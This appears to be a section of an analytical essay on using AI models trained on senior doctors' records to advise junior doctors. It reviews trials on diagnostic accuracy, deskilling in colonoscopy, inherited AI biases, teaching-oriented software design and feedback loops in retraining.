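Other tests of general models on treatment point to smaller gains. In a randomised trial in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 wrote treatment plans for 50 real patients with type 2 diabetes. It left out more necessary drugs than physicians did, but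 included fewer unnecessary ones. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models would probably do better. But the diabetes study scored plans against a guideline, so it didn't test judgement gained from experience either.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

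These are impressive results for software that did not learn by copying a hospital's best doctors. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that much of the improvement came from the underlying general models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it. It also says that specialists, who would normally handle the most difficult cases, did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show how patients would fare.

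The larger limitation for the proposal is that MAI-DxO worked alone and stopped at the diagnosis. The antidepressant experiment shows how much of a system's accuracy can be lost when a doctor makes the final decision. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis, but the right insulin dose for a patient who is eating poorly and coming off steroids depends on a judgement about risk. A system could correctly identify the diabetes, the lung disease and the effect of the steroids and still recommend too much insulin.

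General models therefore weaken the case for training on expert records most where good guidelines exist but juniors don't know them. The case is stronger for frequent decisions that guidelines leave open and whose results specialists see quickly, such as insulin doses. But even for those decisions, none of these experiments directly compared advice from the two kinds of model. Researchers could randomly assign juniors to see an imitation model's dose, advice from a current general model that has the hospital's guideline, or the guideline alone, and then compare their patients' glucose readings.

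Testing could start in a simulated ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used one with a mannequin as the patient, an experimenter playing the nurse, and an AI's recommendations on a screen. A similar room with visible clues, such as a half-eaten lunch on the table, would test whether junior doctors combine the advice with what they can see, without putting a patient at risk.

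## Whether junior doctors learn from the model

No published trial appears to have tested whether junior doctors learn anything lasting from a model trained on senior doctors' treatment records. Evidence on premise 6, that juniors keep the gain after the model is removed, therefore has to come from other software, such as tools that coach students in stitching or mark polyps in the bowel, and from fields outside medicine. Most of it suggests that people make better decisions while the advice is on the screen but learn little from it, though evidence from customer service is the main exception.

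### How to measure retained learning

Juniors improve with ordinary practice anyway, so measuring retained learning requires a comparison group of juniors who never had the model. Suppose new doctors' insulin doses miss the best dose by an average of 3.0 units, and by 2.0 units after six months of ordinary practice. Colleagues who spend the same six months with the model miss by 1.2 units with its advice on view and by 2.4 units without it. Then

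gain while advised = 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 units

retained learning = 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 units

The doctors who used the model learned less than they would have without it. They would probably still say that it had taught them something, because they improved from 3.0 to 2.4 units.

A hospital could run this experiment by randomly assigning several dozen juniors to work with or without the model for six months. It would then switch the model off for everyone, wait a few weeks so that nobody could just repeat recent advice, and compare how the two groups treat new patients. The score should measure the quality of their decisions, for example by how long patients' glucose stays in range, rather than how closely they match the model's advice, because a junior who had memorised the model's errors would match it well.

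The 2026 insulin study could not measure retained learning because its clinicians never again chose doses on their own after seeing the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, based on a literature search in July and August 2026, draws on only one study of doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI.

A few trials with students have roughly the right design. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* randomly assigned 82 students to an hour's training in finding tooth decay on X-rays, with AI or conventionally, and tested them without AI a day later. A test after one day doesn't show what students will remember after six months, and finding decay is a different task from choosing a treatment.

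### Coaching students with experts' movements

*Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the idea of passing on experts' skill. At Johns Hopkins University, the team filmed five experts closing a practice wound. Software measured how the experts turned their hands and how far apart they held their thumb and index finger during each step of a stitch. Twelve medical students with some suturing experience then did the same task, and the software identified the three measurements on which each student differed most from the experts' average.

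Six students watched short clips of an expert doing those steps, each with a sentence describing how their own hand differed. The other six watched an expert complete a whole stitch. Afterwards, the coached students' average gap from the experts had shrunk by 46 per cent of the experts' value, while the other group's had grown by 55 per cent. The students varied so much that even a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.254).

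Gomez and colleagues don't compare gains by experience, although news coverage reported that more experienced students gained the most. They do suggest that beginners may be too busy with the basics to benefit from detailed feedback. Their experiment didn't test retention, because the students saw the feedback again just before their last attempt. It measured how closely students' hands matched the experts', which has the same weakness as concordance, since a student could copy a surgeon's grip without closing the wound any better.

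*Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, a pilot trial with trainee anaesthetists, also found no significant difference in success rates between AI-assisted and conventional training, although the trainees who had used AI were more confident and more satisfied with their training. Hospitals should therefore be wary of judging such software by how much juniors think they have learned.

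### Customer service staff during outages

The most hopeful evidence comes from a large American software company that gave its customer support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers' technical questions in text chats. The assistant's developers had trained it on past conversations, labelled with their outcomes and whether the agent was a top performer. It therefore partly imitated the best staff, much as the proposed model would imitate the best doctors.

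Economists analysed three million chats by 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant. New agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The assistant occasionally broke down for minutes or hours, which showed whether agents had learned from it or were only faster while using it. During these outages, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

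The improvement during outages appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. The agents who followed closely may have learned by trying unfamiliar ways of answering and seeing how customers reacted. They may also have been keener to learn in the first place.

The outage results are less certain than the overall gain in speed. Outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. Chats during outages were 15 to 25 per cent shorter than before the agents had the assistant, compared with 10 to 15 per cent shorter when it was working. It would be odd if agents really were faster without its help. The economists also had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so they could measure only how long each chat took. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment with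 customer service staff at Alibaba, leaves long-term learning to future research.

Even if the agents did learn, their work was easier to learn from than most medical work is. They handled many similar problems a day and got a response from the customer within minutes. When it was working normally, the assistant made no suggestion in 30 to 40 per cent of chats, so the agents kept practising without its help. Insulin dosing could offer similar conditions if the software made no suggestion for some patients, but choosing cancer drugs could not, because the results take years.

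### Colonoscopy after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected polyps on the screen. The best medical evidence on whether using AI changes doctors' unaided skill comes from their detection rates with and without such a tool.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised concern. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

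If the tool caused this fall, it did so within months, in 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The recorded differences between the earlier and later patients don't explain it. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and adjusting for this and for age made the estimated effect slightly larger. But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, or fully explain how the later patients came to be examined without AI. The number of cancers found did not fall.

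In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI tool, then with it, then without it again. The seven "inexperienced" doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

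| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Inexperienced, with each doctor's share of the work held constant | 31.9% | 38.8% | 30.1% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The middle row recalculates the rates as if each doctor had always done the same share of the work as in the first phase, and it shows that the inexperienced doctors' gain disappeared in the last phase. The top row misleadingly suggests that they kept more than half of it, because three doctors, two of them with low detection rates, did very few colonoscopies in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues' own adjusted analysis gives a similar result. The odds of finding a polyp rose by 43 per cent with the tool, but after its removal they were only 3 per cent higher than at the start, which is well within chance.

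The inexperienced doctors therefore seem to have benefited only while they had the tool. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have improved more without it. Their last-phase colonoscopies were, on average, about 17 months after their first-phase ones. That much practice might be expected to help, although Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies.

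The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill among the Polish doctors may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline. Those who already found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients improved, while those with lower detection rates did not. The study team included developers of the system, and none of the doctors were beginners. If this pattern holds generally, it is discouraging for the proposal, which depends on the least skilled doctors learning the most.

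### Losing a skill and never gaining it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which a doctor loses an ability, from never-skilling, in which a doctor never develops the ability because AI does the thinking that would have built it. The Polish doctors could lose a skill because they had spent an average of 28 years acquiring it. Never-skilling is the greater danger in the proposal because doctors in their first year of practice have little skill in insulin dosing to lose.

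A junior doctor's failure to learn is harder to notice than an experienced doctor's loss of skill. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor's work with the same doctor's work before the model arrived, but a junior who has always had the model has no earlier work without it to compare. The junior's decisions would look good until the software failed or the junior moved to a hospital without it.

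Experiments outside medicine show that AI assistance can reduce how much people learn, but does not always do so. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several. In one, high-school students with unrestricted access to generative AI did better in mathematics practice than students without access, but worse on a later test taken without AI. A version of the software designed to guide students' own work largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

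*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. They may have asked because they were struggling, so the help may not have caused the worse performance.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Participants analysed a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the results don't show whether a junior doctor who used the model would treat the next patient better.

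*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals could withhold AI from trainees until they have basic clinical competence. Juniors would then develop their own skills before they start to rely on advice. But they would go without the AI's help when they make the most mistakes, which is a serious drawback on a ward with no specialist to ask.

### Learning the model's mistakes

People can also learn the wrong thing from a model. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of cells in two colours. Whichever colour was more common determined whether the patient had the disease. Some volunteers saw recommendations from a supposed AI that was always wrong about one kind of picture and right about every other kind. The table shows how often volunteers misjudged the kind it got wrong.

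| Volunteers | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 199 people: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Same experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment with 197 people: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Same experiment: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, volunteers who had used the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped using it, far more often than people who had never seen it. They also tended to judge evenly mixed pictures, which the AI had never shown them, in the direction of its error. The bottom row suggests that withholding AI until juniors are competent may not protect them, because volunteers who had already done the task well alone still followed the AI's mistakes when they began using it.

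The volunteers were members of the public doing a task with no real patients, and the second phase followed immediately. Unlike them, a doctor who sees a patient's blood sugar fall too low has a reason to drop a bad habit. But many mistakes in treatment records have no such visible result. A junior doctor who learned from a model to leave high blood sugar untreated might see nothing go wrong for years.

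*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. If the criteria are good, this is the result the proposal is meant to produce, since the clinicians seem to have picked up a way of judging that nobody had explained to them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Warnings might also make juniors slower to learn from good advice.

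### Software designed to teach

Most of these systems gave their users an answer. Software that made juniors do more of the work might teach them more. The simplest change is to hide the model's dose until the junior has entered one. The junior then has to think the case through, and can compare the two doses to see where they differ from the specialists.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether attempting a problem before seeing an AI's answer is enough for people to learn. In one, students learned more from an AI's solutions to mathematics problems if they had attempted the problems first. But in 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested several designs on people making choices about nutrition. Those who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation made better decisions but did not learn. People learned only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation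 and had to reach the decision themselves.

For the patient whose steroid dose doctors had halved that morning, the screen could highlight that change and the recent readings, then let the junior choose the insulin dose. It would show the recommended dose only if the junior's choice was far from it. Juniors would perform somewhat worse while using the model this way but would learn more, so a hospital might use it for stable patients or for practice on past cases, and show the dose immediately for all other patients.

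Giving reasons is harder, because an imitation model learns specialists' orders without their reasons. The explanations shown with its advice may be medically wrong, as in the insulin study, and a junior doctor who remembers a wrong reason will apply it to other patients. Specialists could instead write short explanations for a few hundred typical cases, and the software would show the relevant one when a similar patient appeared.

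Software has a clearer advantage in finding contrasting cases. It can search thousands of records for two patients with the same weight, kidney function and glucose readings, one of whom received 16 units of insulin and the other 10. If the only other recorded difference is that one patient had just stopped taking steroids, a junior doctor comparing the two can learn to check for that. Some pairs will mislead because the real reason for the different doses wasn't recorded, so a specialist would need to check the pairs before juniors used them.

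Juniors also need to find out what happened to their patients. The software could show each junior the next morning's glucose beside the dose they chose, the dose the model recommended and the results of similar patients. Juniors can't reliably judge a dose from a single result, since a good dose can be followed by a bad reading. A month of results would show whether a junior regularly gives too much.

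The software should give less help as the junior doctor improves. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes redundant or even disruptive once the learner has formed a mental picture of the problem. A doctor can be an expert in one condition and a beginner in another, so the software would have to reduce its help separately for each kind of decision.

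### What a supervisor adds

A supervisor at the bedside can see an uneaten lunch and ask the junior what it means for tonight's insulin. From the answer, the supervisor learns whether the junior misunderstood how steroids work or just missed the clue, and can correct that mistake. The model receives only the dose, which the junior may have got right for the wrong reason. A supervisor can also let a junior struggle with a safe decision but step in on a dangerous one.

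Human teaching varies, though, and there is too little of it. At the software company, managers had time to review only a small fraction of agents' conversations, and often told them to work faster without explaining how. A consultant on a busy round may change the dose a junior chose without explaining why, which teaches the junior no more than seeing the new dose on a screen would.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a comparison in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with diagnostic software scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert 54, and those who studied alone 38. The sample is so small that the software could still be much worse than the expert, but the result suggests that studying with it is better than studying alone. Reading images also suits software unusually well, because the trainee and the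 software work from the same image.

The model can be used alongside human teaching. In the pilot trial with anaesthetists, teachers' review sessions with trainees were shorter when the trainees had used AI, and the trainees did more of the talking. A specialist who visits a clinic once a month could review the ten cases in which the junior and the model disagreed most, which would use the teaching time much better than reviewing ten cases at random.

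### When advised decisions become training data

When developers retrain an imitation model on a hospital's latest records, juniors will have made many of the recorded decisions with advice from the previous version.

Suppose specialists gave a certain kind of patient 16 units of insulin in 55 per cent of cases and 12 units in the rest, and that 12 was actually better. Software that displays the most likely dose recommends 16. If juniors follow it for 80 per cent of patients and otherwise choose as the specialists did, the share of patients who get 16 units becomes

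0.80 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.91

If juniors also absorb the habit, as Vicente and Matute's volunteers did, their unaided choices shift to 91 per cent as well. After the next round of training, the share is

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.91 = 0.98

Specialists were almost evenly split and now nearly all choose 16 units, although nobody has learned anything new about which dose is better. De-Arteaga and colleagues' method, which uses a 95 per cent confidence threshold, could now accept 16 units as a dose on which experts agree. Learning from outcomes would also become harder, because hardly any patients would still receive 12 units. The same process would strengthen a good majority choice, but the records would look equally convincing whether the choice was good or bad.

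In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate a related loop in models that predict outcomes. When doctors act on a model's warnings and prevent some of the harm it predicts, the new records contain patients who looked high-risk but did well. After one round of retraining on such records, the models' specificity, their ability to avoid false alarms, fell by 9 to 39 per cent. The simulation did not include changes in doctors' own judgement, but *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which people who repeatedly used biased AI became more biased themselves.

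Developers can weaken the loop by recording, for each decision, whether the model's advice was visible and what the junior had entered before seeing it. They could then train new versions only on decisions doctors made unaided and on specialists' reviews of difficult cases. The hospital could also turn the model off for a small random sample of low-risk patients, which would give juniors practice and provide new records for training.

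In fifteen years, today's junior doctors will be the experienced doctors whose decisions a developer wants to copy. If they never learned to choose doses for themselves, even careful records of their unaided decisions will show less skill than the records of the specialists they replaced. A hospital that wants only decision support can ignore premise 6 for now, but it will eventually need doctors who learned to decide without an imitation model if it wants to keep updating one.
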